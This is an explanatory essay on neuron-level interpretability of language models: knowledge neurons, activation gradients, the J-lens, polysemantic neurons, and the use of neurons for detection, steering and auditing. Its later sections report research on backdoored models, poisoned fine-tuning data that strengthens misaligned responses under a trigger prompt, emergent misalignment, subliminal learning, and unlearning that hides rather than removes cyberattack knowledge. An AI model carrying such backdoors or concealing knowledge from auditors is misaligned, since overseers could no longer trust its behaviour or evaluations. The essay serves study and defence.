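When a model completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa", the answer has to come from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Researchers once proposed that a few identifiable MLP neurons store each such fact, but later evidence favours an account in which many neurons each contribute a little. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that these contributions can still be interpreted. They also address the dispute over polysemantic neurons by examining what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire.

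### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), pointed out that a plain MLP layer has almost the same form as a key-value memory, a component that compares an input with a list of stored keys and returns a mixture of the matching values. Leaving out biases, the layer computes

$$\text{output} = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i ,$$

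where the key $k_i$ contains neuron $i$'s input weights and the value $v_i$ is its output vector, written $w_i$ in earlier formulas. The neuron's activation, $f(x \cdot k_i)$, sets how much of the value the layer returns. A standard key-value memory applies a softmax to these numbers, so they sum to one and the memories compete. An MLP has no such step, and hundreds of memories can be strongly active at once.

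Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key captures one or more patterns in the text, and that its value represents the distribution of tokens that follow them. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), a critique by Niu and colleagues, describes one key that Geva and colleagues found, which responds to periods of time ending in the letter "a". This pattern is readable, but it mixes meaning with spelling and isn't a fact.

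Gated MLPs fit the key-value description slightly less well, because two sets of input weights share the role of the key, and the activation can be negative, so the layer can subtract a value as well as add it. Researchers still use the comparison. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, argues that a model's own neurons are almost as easy to interpret as the units a sparse autoencoder learns.

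### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons that express particular facts. They treated a fact as a triple, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa, and used fill-in-the-blank prompts. With integrated gradients, starting from an activation of zero, they scored how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the correct answer. They kept neurons that scored highly on several differently worded prompts for the same fact. A neuron that matters for "The capital of Canada is ___" but not for "Canada's government sits in ___" probably has more to do with the wording than with the fact.

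Suppressing the selected neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. The neurons also tended to be active on other text that expressed the same fact. In two preliminary case studies, Dai and colleagues tried using the neurons to update or erase facts. They acknowledged that filling in a blank is a narrow test of knowledge, and that they hadn't explored how knowledge neurons interact or whether a model can use a stored fact in reasoning.

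The intervention is weak evidence that the selected neurons store the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. The method selects neurons because the probability of "Ottawa" depends on them, so changing them should change that probability. A neuron that promotes Canadian cities in any text about Canada would show the same effect without storing the fact, and so might one that promotes capitals in general, since every rewording of the prompt asks for a capital.

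Niu and colleagues raised a related objection after applying the same kind of editing to grammar, including the agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun. They could alter some grammatical behaviour too. If the procedure finds "this/these" neurons as readily as "Ottawa" neurons, its success with facts isn't evidence of a special store of knowledge. They also found that edited facts often didn't carry over to reversed questions or synonyms. A model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital, and should treat a synonym of the new answer as correct.

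They concluded that the knowledge neuron thesis is "at best, an oversimplification". The comparison with grammar seems the stronger of their two arguments. A model might store the two directions of a fact separately, so editing one would leave the other unchanged even if both were stored in identifiable neurons. But the failures do show that changing the answer to one kind of question is not enough to change the model's knowledge of a fact.

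### Shifting one activation at a time

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, directly measured how much an answer's probability changes when a neuron's activation changes, which ranking neurons by importance doesn't show. They took prompts that a model answers correctly, such as a question about the capital of Japan, shifted one neuron's activation by amounts between −10 and 10 in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer, "Tokyo", at each step. This takes about 100 runs for one neuron on one prompt, or about 46 million runs per prompt for all the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, so they sampled neurons at random.

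For most neurons, the change in probability was close to proportional to the shift. The slope of this relationship is the neuron empirical gradient. If it is 0.00001, raising the activation by 2 raises the probability of "Tokyo" by 0.00002. Zhao and colleagues counted a neuron as linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction.

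They then looked for a cheaper estimate. The obvious candidate is the ordinary gradient from a backward pass, but its correlation with the measured slopes was poor, and often only because the sign was wrong. They therefore multiplied it by the sign of the neuron's activation and called the result NeurGrad. The last three columns give each estimate's correlation with the measured slopes:

| Model | Linear neurons | Ordinary gradient | Integrated gradients | NeurGrad |
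|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 92.0% | −0.89 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.6% | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.4% | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.5% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

NeurGrad took 0.16 seconds on Llama 2 7B, compared with 19 seconds for integrated gradients, but it was less accurate than integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 8B. Its average error there was 3.6 millionths, compared with 1.9 millionths for integrated gradients and 4.9 millionths for the ordinary gradient.

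The sign correction is odd because Zhao and colleagues explain the linearity by noting that any smooth function looks straight over a short enough range. In that case, the slope should equal the ordinary gradient, including its sign. Perhaps a "positive" shift in the experiment moved an activation away from zero, making negative activations more negative. That would preserve the linearity but change which neurons count as favouring the answer.

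The results still fit poorly with the idea that a fact belongs to a few neurons. When Zhao and colleagues added up the sizes of the slopes, from the strongest neuron to the weakest, the total grew steadily until they had included every neuron. About half of the neurons had positive slopes and half negative. They also shifted random groups of neurons, each neuron in the direction that should favour the correct answer. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of at least 0.7, even with 4,096 neurons.

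Suppose the probability of "Tokyo" has a slope of 0.00001, positive or negative, with respect to each of those 4,096 neurons, and each neuron shifts by 0.5 in the direction that raises the probability. The probability rises by about 0.02. If the directions were random, the typical change would be 64 times smaller. So a large enough group of neurons with no particular connection to Japan can noticeably change the probability of "Tokyo" if someone chooses the direction of every shift. An effect on the probability of a fact is therefore weak evidence that the neurons store it, unless the effect is much larger than for other neurons whose shift directions are chosen in the same way.

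A slope describes what would happen if an activation changed, so a neuron with an activation of zero can have a steep slope and contribute nothing to the answer. An equal split between positive and negative slopes is also what one would expect if most neurons had tiny, incidental effects. The slopes therefore don't show that the whole network stores the capital of Japan.

Slopes in probability also vary with the model's confidence. Adding 0.1 to the logit of "Tokyo" raises its probability by about 0.025 when that probability is 50 per cent, but by only about 0.001 when it is 99 per cent. A neuron can therefore look 25 times as important on one prompt as on another, even though it adds the same amount to the logit on both. Zhao and colleagues found that slopes vary between prompts, which limits their use for editing.

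### Reading an output vector with the J-lens

A neuron can fire on many kinds of text, but it can only add a positive or negative multiple of one vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Interpreting that vector is a much smaller task than cataloguing everything that activates the neuron.

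The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to take the dot product of its output vector with each token's unembedding vector, as in the "Paris" example. This amounts to a logit lens, which Hugging Face's *J-Space* calls the simplest way to inspect an intermediate layer. The logit lens sends the residual stream straight to the unembedding, skipping the remaining layers. It works fairly well for late neurons and badly for early ones, because later layers may transform an early neuron's output before it affects any word.

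The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes those layers into account. Anthropic researchers introduced it on the Transformer Circuits Thread to find representations that a model could readily put into words. It provides a vector for each token in the vocabulary, which can be compared with the model's internal state. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude sviluppa uno spazio di lavoro simile al cervello umano*, the lens computes the average effect an internal activation would have on the probability that the model produces a given word later. When Claude was asked for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, "Mars" appeared in the lens's readings of its middle layers well before Claude produced "red".

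In simplified form, if $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $r^{(l)}$ the residual stream after layer $l$, the lens vector and the reading of a neuron with activation $h_i$ are

$$j_v^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial r^{(l)}}\right], \qquad \text{reading}_v = h_i\,\big(w_i \cdot j_v^{(l)}\big),$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over many texts. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, a neuron's output vector is (1, 0) and the unembedding vector for "John" is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so the logit lens finds no connection. But if a later layer always adds half of the first coordinate to the second, each unit of the neuron's activation raises the logit of "John" by 0.5, and the J-lens picks this up.

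Averaging can hide a neuron's effect. If the later layer adds half of the first coordinate in some texts and subtracts half in equally many others, the average is 0, and the lens would show nothing for a neuron that affects "John" in every text. The average seems particularly likely to misrepresent the effect of a neuron that acts through attention, because attention depends heavily on the context.

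### One neuron for two Johns

Shone and Dunlap's main example is L28 n2760, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It adds "John" when a prompt asks about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks like a typical polysemantic neuron when judged only by its inputs, but its function is obvious from its output.

Choi and colleagues' automatic description of the neuron that helps produce "John" doesn't mention "John". The neuron fires before the word appears, so its top examples may not point to the word. Similarly, the most useful thing to know about the "an" neuron in GPT-2 is the word that comes next.

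The sign of the activation also matters. The neuron's activation is always negative when the gate is open, so in practice the neuron adds a negative multiple of its output vector. If the activation is −8 and the lens gives the output vector a value of −0.1 for "John", the neuron contributes −8 × −0.1, or +0.8. Someone who read the vector without checking the gate would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John". Positive activations occur only when the gate is nearly closed, and they are small, so they would lower "John" only slightly.

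"John" may not be one concept. The saint and the program share the name, and the lens can't distinguish them because it has one vector per token. The same would be true of a neuron that promotes "bank" for both rivers and money, or "May" for both the month and the verb. A test based on tokens counts each of these as one role, which is fair if the question is which word the neuron helps to produce. If what later neurons do depends on which John the text is about, that information has to come from elsewhere, just as other neurons have to distinguish a cat from a car after 4e:55 fires.

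### How often a neuron adds two concepts at once

To find out whether such neurons are typical, Shone and Dunlap combined a census of neurons with a closer audit. They report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. Most of the evidence for polysemantic neurons, including Liu and colleagues' long lists of separate descriptions for one neuron, concerns inputs, so it is compatible with this claim. The claim also differs from the positions of Cammarata, who looks for what a neuron's inputs have in common, and Tigges and colleagues, who compare the circuits around a neuron.

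It does bear on superposition, however. In the toy code described earlier, the first neuron fires for features A and C, and the second for B and C. Suppose the network has to raise a different token for each feature, the tokens' vectors $u_A$, $u_B$ and $u_C$ are perpendicular, and the features are equally common. The output vectors with the smallest squared error are

$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2u_A - u_B + u_C), \qquad w_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2u_B - u_A + u_C).$$

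Adding the vectors of whichever neurons are active gives these logits:

| Feature present | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| B | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correct token always scores highest, even though each neuron promotes two unrelated tokens. If models recalled facts mainly through codes like this, output vectors that promote two unrelated things should be common. They were found in only 1 per cent of cases, which is evidence against this kind of code. Lists of top-activating texts couldn't have provided this evidence.

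How far we can rely on it depends on whether the test would detect such neurons. In the example, the first neuron promotes token A twice as strongly as token C. A real output vector affects the whole vocabulary, so the tokens it promotes most might be "John", "Johnny", "Jon" and "Johann", followed at half the strength by words about sailing. Someone who reads only the first four would see one concept. The same bias affects inputs, where a neuron's strongest examples look more consistent than its weaker ones.

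How the judge decides whether concepts are related is equally important. A lenient judge who treats "Ottawa" and "maple" as one concept because both relate to Canada will find few mixtures. If a judge recognises only half of the real mixtures and never reports a false one, a measured rate of 1 per cent means a true rate of 2 per cent. If the judge recognises one in ten, the true rate is 10 per cent. Pooled readings from two random neurons would measure the share of mixtures the judge recognises, like the mixed examples suggested for the audit of Qwen3-32B.

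The sample size limits how precisely the rate of mixtures can be estimated. For example, 3 mixtures in 300 cases would give a rate of 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. The cases also need to represent the situations of interest, since a sample of strong activations provides little evidence about weak ones. Even a low rate per neuron can make mixtures likely in a large circuit. If a circuit has 200 neurons and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of adding two unrelated concepts, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one does.

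Although only 1 per cent of cases are mixtures, the other 99 per cent don't necessarily have a clear concept. GPT-2's entropy neurons affect the model's confidence without promoting any particular word, so they would never count as mixtures of two concepts. Neurons that no one can interpret might not count either. The share of neurons with one readable role could therefore be much lower than the low rate of mixtures suggests.

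### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

A reading is also less useful if the same vector means different things in different layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and concluded that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis. Several earlier studies had suggested that representations change between layers, which would make it hard to compare neurons from different parts of a model.

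A shared code across layers is plausible because later layers read the same residual stream that earlier layers add to. If layer 20 used a completely different code, it would have to translate or ignore everything earlier layers had written. With a shared code, layer 20 and earlier layers can add to the same direction when their inputs support the same word.

Moving an output tests this without relying on the lens or on a judge. One removes a neuron's contribution from its own layer, adds the same vector at another, and checks whether the model's predictions change in the way they would have without the move. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because a move also changes which layers can read the vector:

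| Where the vector enters | A neuron in layer 12 can read it | A neuron in layer 20 can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 (original) | Yes | Yes |
| Layer 15 | No | Yes |
| Layer 25 | No | No |

If the effect disappears after the vector is moved to layer 25, the vector may have lost its meaning there, or it may have been added too late for the neuron that normally uses it. Normalisation may also weaken the vector's effect in a layer where the stream is longer. A vector of length 1 is 10 per cent as long as a stream of length 10 but only 2.5 per cent as long as a stream of length 40. Late addition and smaller relative size both make outputs look less portable than they are, so a finding that meaning survives most moves is more convincing than the opposite finding would have been.

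### Why it takes many neurons to lose a fact

Shone and Dunlap also traced the neurons involved in recalling particular facts, and found that one usually has to change many of them before the model gets the fact wrong. This may seem to contradict Dai and colleagues, who changed how strongly a model expressed a fact with a few neurons. A simple example with made-up numbers shows that both can be right. Suppose a model is choosing between "Ottawa" and "Toronto", the logit of "Ottawa" is 2.2 higher, and 20 neurons each contribute 0.3 to the difference:

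| Neurons removed | Logit difference | Probability of "Ottawa" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 87% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 8 | −0.2 | 45% |

Removing three neurons clearly lowers the probability of the answer, but the answer changes only when the eighth is removed. The neurons' contributions in this example add up, with none acting as a backup for another, and together they give the answer more support than it needs. Self-repair would further raise the number of neurons that must be removed to change the answer. So would a second route to the answer, like Claude's shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and Shone and Dunlap describe facts as recalled through several paths.

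The number of neurons that must be removed to change the answer therefore reflects how strongly the model favors that answer as much as how widely it spreads the fact. If the logit difference were 0.5 instead of 2.2, removing two of the same neurons would be enough. A fair comparison between facts would use ones on which the model is about equally confident, or report the share of the logit difference that each neuron supplies.

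The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the result shows more than redundancy. If recall used an arbitrary code, the neurons behind "Ottawa" might individually promote "Tuesday", "copper" and "violin", with the unwanted parts cancelling in the sum. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but readable. On that account, Dai and colleagues were right that single neurons are worth examining, but wrong to expect a small set of neurons for each fact.

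Using the J-lens to interpret these neurons is somewhat circular. The lens measures a vector's average effect on each token, and neurons that matter for the answer "Ottawa" are likely to promote "Ottawa" on average, so the lens will tend to show "Ottawa" for them whatever else they do. Neurons that promote "Canada" or "capital" are better evidence, because those words aren't the answer. It would also help to know how often a judge finds the same neurons "related" to another fact with the same kind of answer, such as the capital of Australia. A neuron for capital cities in general would be judged related to both facts, and most facts about countries share much of their vocabulary.

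The lens may also miss part of the process. Punto Informatico reports that when Anthropic's researchers removed from Claude the "J-space", the part of its activity that the lens identifies, its factual memory was undamaged, but its multi-step reasoning became worse than that of the much smaller Haiku model. Llama may differ from Claude, and removing the J-space is a different intervention from switching off neurons. But if a model can recall simple facts without the J-space, a list of neurons with sensible readings could be accurate and still leave out much of how the model retrieves a fact. To measure how much the list leaves out, researchers could switch off only the neurons without clear readings and check whether the model still recalls the fact.

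## Using neurons to detect text and audit fine-tuned models

If single neurons have readable functions, they should be useful in practice, however one defines "one meaning". In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap used neurons from open-weight models to detect harmful text, steer models, and look for hidden behaviours trained into a model. Neurons are already part of the model, whereas sparse autoencoders, probes and trained steering vectors all need extra training or labelled examples.

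### Choosing neurons without labels

Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that seemed to match a topic, rather than comparing labelled groups of texts. They used the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, its automatic description, and the J-lens reading of its output vector. Either an agent based on Claude or a simple similarity search chose the neurons. A similarity search usually turns texts into vectors and returns the ones closest to a query, so the query "phishing" might find a neuron described as responding to fraudulent emails.

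Combining these sources makes sense because each can mislead. For example, the description of the neuron that writes "John" doesn't mention "John". Similar descriptions can also hide different effects. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread assembled 10 groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions, but only one feature in each group steered the answer to a given prompt. In a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features all looked related to blue, but neither the strongest examples nor the downstream effects of one of them were specific to blue. These were learned features rather than neurons, and the researchers built the groups to be confusing, so the experiment doesn't show how often descriptions mislead in practice.

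### Detecting harmful text

To use a neuron as a detector, one runs a text through the model and flags the text if the neuron's activation passes a threshold at the relevant pole. Shone and Dunlap call the neurons zero-shot detectors because nobody trains them for the task. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

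A made-up neuron that responds to attempts to trick someone out of money shows why it might do better than a keyword:

| Text | Contains "scam" | Strongest activation | Should be flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay the fee today and we will release your inheritance" | No | 7 | Yes |
| "How banks detect a scam" | Yes | 1 | No |

Keyword search misclassifies both texts. Similarity search may rank the second text higher because it is closer to the topic of scams. By the middle layers, attention has combined information from the whole text so far, so a neuron there can respond to what the writer is trying to do.

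A detector combines a neuron's activations across tokens into one score per text, and the way it combines them can change the result. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 8 on 2 tokens of a 200-token harmful message and 0 on the rest, while a harmless message has an activation of 0.1 on every token. The averages are 0.08 and 0.1, so the harmless message scores higher. Taking the maximum gives 8 and 0.1, which correctly ranks the harmful message higher, but long texts have more chances to produce one high value by accident.

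Trained classifiers have two advantages over a single neuron. They can combine many neurons or directions, and they learn from labels which text the user wants to flag. A neuron for explosions will fire on quarry reports as well as on threats, and no threshold will separate the two. Tigges and colleagues report 95 per cent accuracy for their descriptions, but that accuracy doesn't carry over to detecting harm, because a neuron can match its description perfectly and still be a poor detector of harm.

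On the other hand, a classifier can learn accidental features of its training examples, which may be why some hallucination classifiers failed on new kinds of task. A neuron chosen by its description can't fail in this way. A fair comparison would therefore include harmful text from sources the classifier has never seen.

A separate language model that checks every message can double the cost of running a system, according to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, while a probe on the monitored model's activations adds almost nothing because that model computes them anyway. Reading individual neurons also adds little cost when those activations are available. But a detector needs a low false-alarm rate when harmful messages are rare. If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, only about 8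 per cent of the flagged messages are harmful. Single neurons would probably work best as a first filter, with a stronger classifier checking the messages they flag.

### Steering with output vectors

To steer with a neuron, one can add a multiple of its output vector directly to the residual stream,

$$r \leftarrow r + \alpha\, w_i ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Unlike scaling the activation, this works even when the neuron is off. Shone and Dunlap found that output vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. This is better evidence about what the neurons do than their results on detection.

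It is a little surprising that neurons steer as well as trained methods, since a trained steering vector can point in any direction while a neuron's output vector is fixed. One possible reason is that there are hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, so there is a good chance that one has an output vector pointing in roughly the right direction. A fair test would therefore choose the neurons before looking at any steering results.

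A direction that detects a behavior well can still fail to steer it. Anthropic found that simple probes could detect when models with a backdoor were about to behave dangerously. A backdoor is a trained response that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from the six questions used in Anthropic's work and tried to use it to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. It worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor doesn't normally know its trigger.

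Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. Researchers who claim that two methods steer equally well therefore need to compare them at equal levels of damage, measured on free text.

### Pushing neurons beyond their normal range

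Choosing neurons by their descriptions will miss those whose descriptions are wrong. An alternative is to steer every neuron in the model, one at a time, in both directions, and record the model's reply to the same question. For Llama 3.1 8B, this would take 917,504 replies. This method needs no labels or descriptions, and it can find effects nobody thought to look for.

How much we can learn from the replies about a neuron's ordinary role depends on how far its activation is raised. Suppose the residual stream has length 20, the neuron's output vector has length 0.5 and its activation normally stays below 4. The neuron then normally adds a vector of length 2 at most. Raising its activation to 60 adds a vector of length 30, longer than the stream itself. If the two are perpendicular, the total length is $\sqrt{20^2 + 30^2} = 36$. The next normalisation then shrinks everything else in the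 stream to 20/36, or 55 per cent, of its usual size. At an activation of 4, it would stay above 99 per cent.

A strange reply after such a push could come from the direction of the output vector or from the loss of other information. Testing random vectors of the same length can help distinguish these causes. If random vectors produce a strange reply 1 time in 100, the sweep of Llama would contain about 9,000 strange replies even if no neuron had any special connection with them.

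The sign of the push is also a problem. The "John" neuron's strong activations are all negative, so a strong positive push would make it suppress "John" far more than it ever does in ordinary text. For neurons like this, half of the sweep tests behavior that the model hardly ever shows.

Raising the activation in small steps would be more informative. If the reply starts to change while the activation is still within its normal range, the neuron may well have that effect in ordinary use. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence near the ends of this range, so the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations is a reasonable place to test. If the change appears only at 15 times the normal maximum, it shows how the later layers respond to an unusual vector. That can help someone searching for ways to make a model misbehave, but it doesn't show what the neuron does in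 ordinary use. Even a test within the normal range doesn't show when the neuron fires, because the researcher sets the activation instead of letting the context determine it.

### Comparing each neuron with its earlier self

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. To learn what fine-tuning changed, an auditor can compare the model before and after, which researchers call model diffing. Anthropic likens this to the "diff" tools that let a programmer review the 50 lines an update changed instead of a million lines of code.

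Auditing only the training data can miss a backdoor. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating, all with a prompt telling it to care only about passing the test. The model gave misaligned responses about 7 per cent of the time, much as it did before this training. When they mixed in clean examples with a normal prompt, so that only 20 per cent of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16 per cent under the special prompt but didn't change under a normal one. They suggest that the clean examples teach the model to connect the bad behaviour with the prompt instead of the task. Someone who checked either set of examples separately could reasonably conclude it was harmless.

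Neurons are easy to compare between a model and its fine-tuned version because fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights without reordering them. Neuron 500 in layer 10 of the new model therefore has an obvious counterpart in the old one. Separately trained GPT-2 models have no such correspondence, and matching SAE units between models takes extra work. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had to fine-tune the SAE's dictionary along with the model to follow how its features changed.

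There are two natural things to compare: the neuron's weights, and its activations when both models read the same text. Some made-up neurons in a model with a backdoor show why both matter:

| Neuron | Cosine similarity of old and new output vectors | Activation on the trigger before | Activation on the trigger after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cause | 0.99 | 0 | 6 |
| New effect | 0.20 | 6 | 6 |
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 6 | 6 |

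Fine-tuning can reuse a neuron's function by making it fire on a trigger as well, while it still writes the same vector as before. It can also change what a neuron writes when it fires on the same text as before. In the first case, the neuron's input weights may not have changed, because a change in an earlier layer could activate it on the trigger. An audit that compared only each neuron's own weights would then miss it.

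Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in models with three kinds of planted behaviour: backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly much more generally. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that another model generated, even though the data seems unrelated to the trait. For example, a model that likes owls might pass this preference on through lists of numbers. Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind each behaviour and built methods that search for the behaviour from the weights. They report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

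Subliminal learning is the most interesting of the three cases for an auditor, because reading the training data would reveal little. But all three involve narrow training, which may make the resulting models easier to audit than ordinary ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong biases in a model's activations, even on the first few tokens of random text. Those biases were enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, including in a model with emergent misalignment. A behaviour learned from a small part of a large, varied training run might leave much weaker biases.

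*Watch the Weights* (2025) provides some evidence that audits can work outside such planted cases. Its weight-based method uncovered specific topics that instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen had been fine-tuned on, including marketing strategies and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Nobody was trying to hide these harmless topics, so finding a concealed behaviour could be much harder. An auditor also needs a low rate of false alarms. Every fine-tuned model has some neurons that changed more than the rest, and it is easy to read something sinister into a few of their descriptions. Running the same audit on models with no planted behaviour would measure how often this happens.

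### Does fine-tuning reuse existing neurons?

Shone and Dunlap conclude from this comparison that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. If they are right, auditors could describe the neurons only once, in the base model, and apply the same descriptions to every version derived from it.

The claim is plausible, because brief training can more easily activate an existing function than build a new one. It also fits the evidence that H-neurons already predicted hallucinations before instruction tuning. But the similarity of a neuron's weights before and after fine-tuning is weak evidence on its own. If fine-tuning changes an output vector by 1 per cent of its length in a perpendicular direction, its cosine similarity to the original is still 0.99995. Almost every neuron could have a similarity this high, including those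 unrelated to the new behaviour.

Steering the base model is a better test of whether a neuron already had the relevant function. If it did, activating it there should produce something like the behaviour that fine-tuning later made common. Switching the neuron off in the fine-tuned model should weaken that behaviour more than switching off other neurons whose activations changed by a similar amount. An auditor who doesn't yet know the new behaviour should also be able to predict it from the neuron's old description.

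Nanda's concern about combinations of neurons applies here too. A fine-tuned model might give dangerous advice when it activates a neuron for giving instructions together with one for medical topics, even though both neurons keep their old functions and labels.

### Low scores after unlearning

Shone and Dunlap also examined 23 public models that had been trained to forget material related to cyberattacks. This form of fine-tuning, called unlearning, is meant to remove hazardous knowledge while preserving other abilities. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the models' accuracy on WMDP-cyber, the standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, had fallen towards chance, while their general performance held up.

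The researchers then measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

A low score can therefore be misleading, because to answer a multiple-choice question, the model has to know the subject, compare the options and choose one in the required format. Damage to any of these abilities lowers the score. A weakness of the new measurement is that the wording of the options can give away some answers. Applying it to a model that had never learned the material would show how often this happens.

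Infobae notes that the study covered public models rather than Anthropic's commercial ones and didn't test whether any of them could give practical help with an attack. The researchers suspect that once a model has hazardous knowledge, training may not be able to remove it completely, partly because it is connected to other subjects. They suggest separating hazardous information during the original training instead. Anthropic has studied a version of this called modular pretraining, which confines knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses to parts of the model that a developer can switch on or off.
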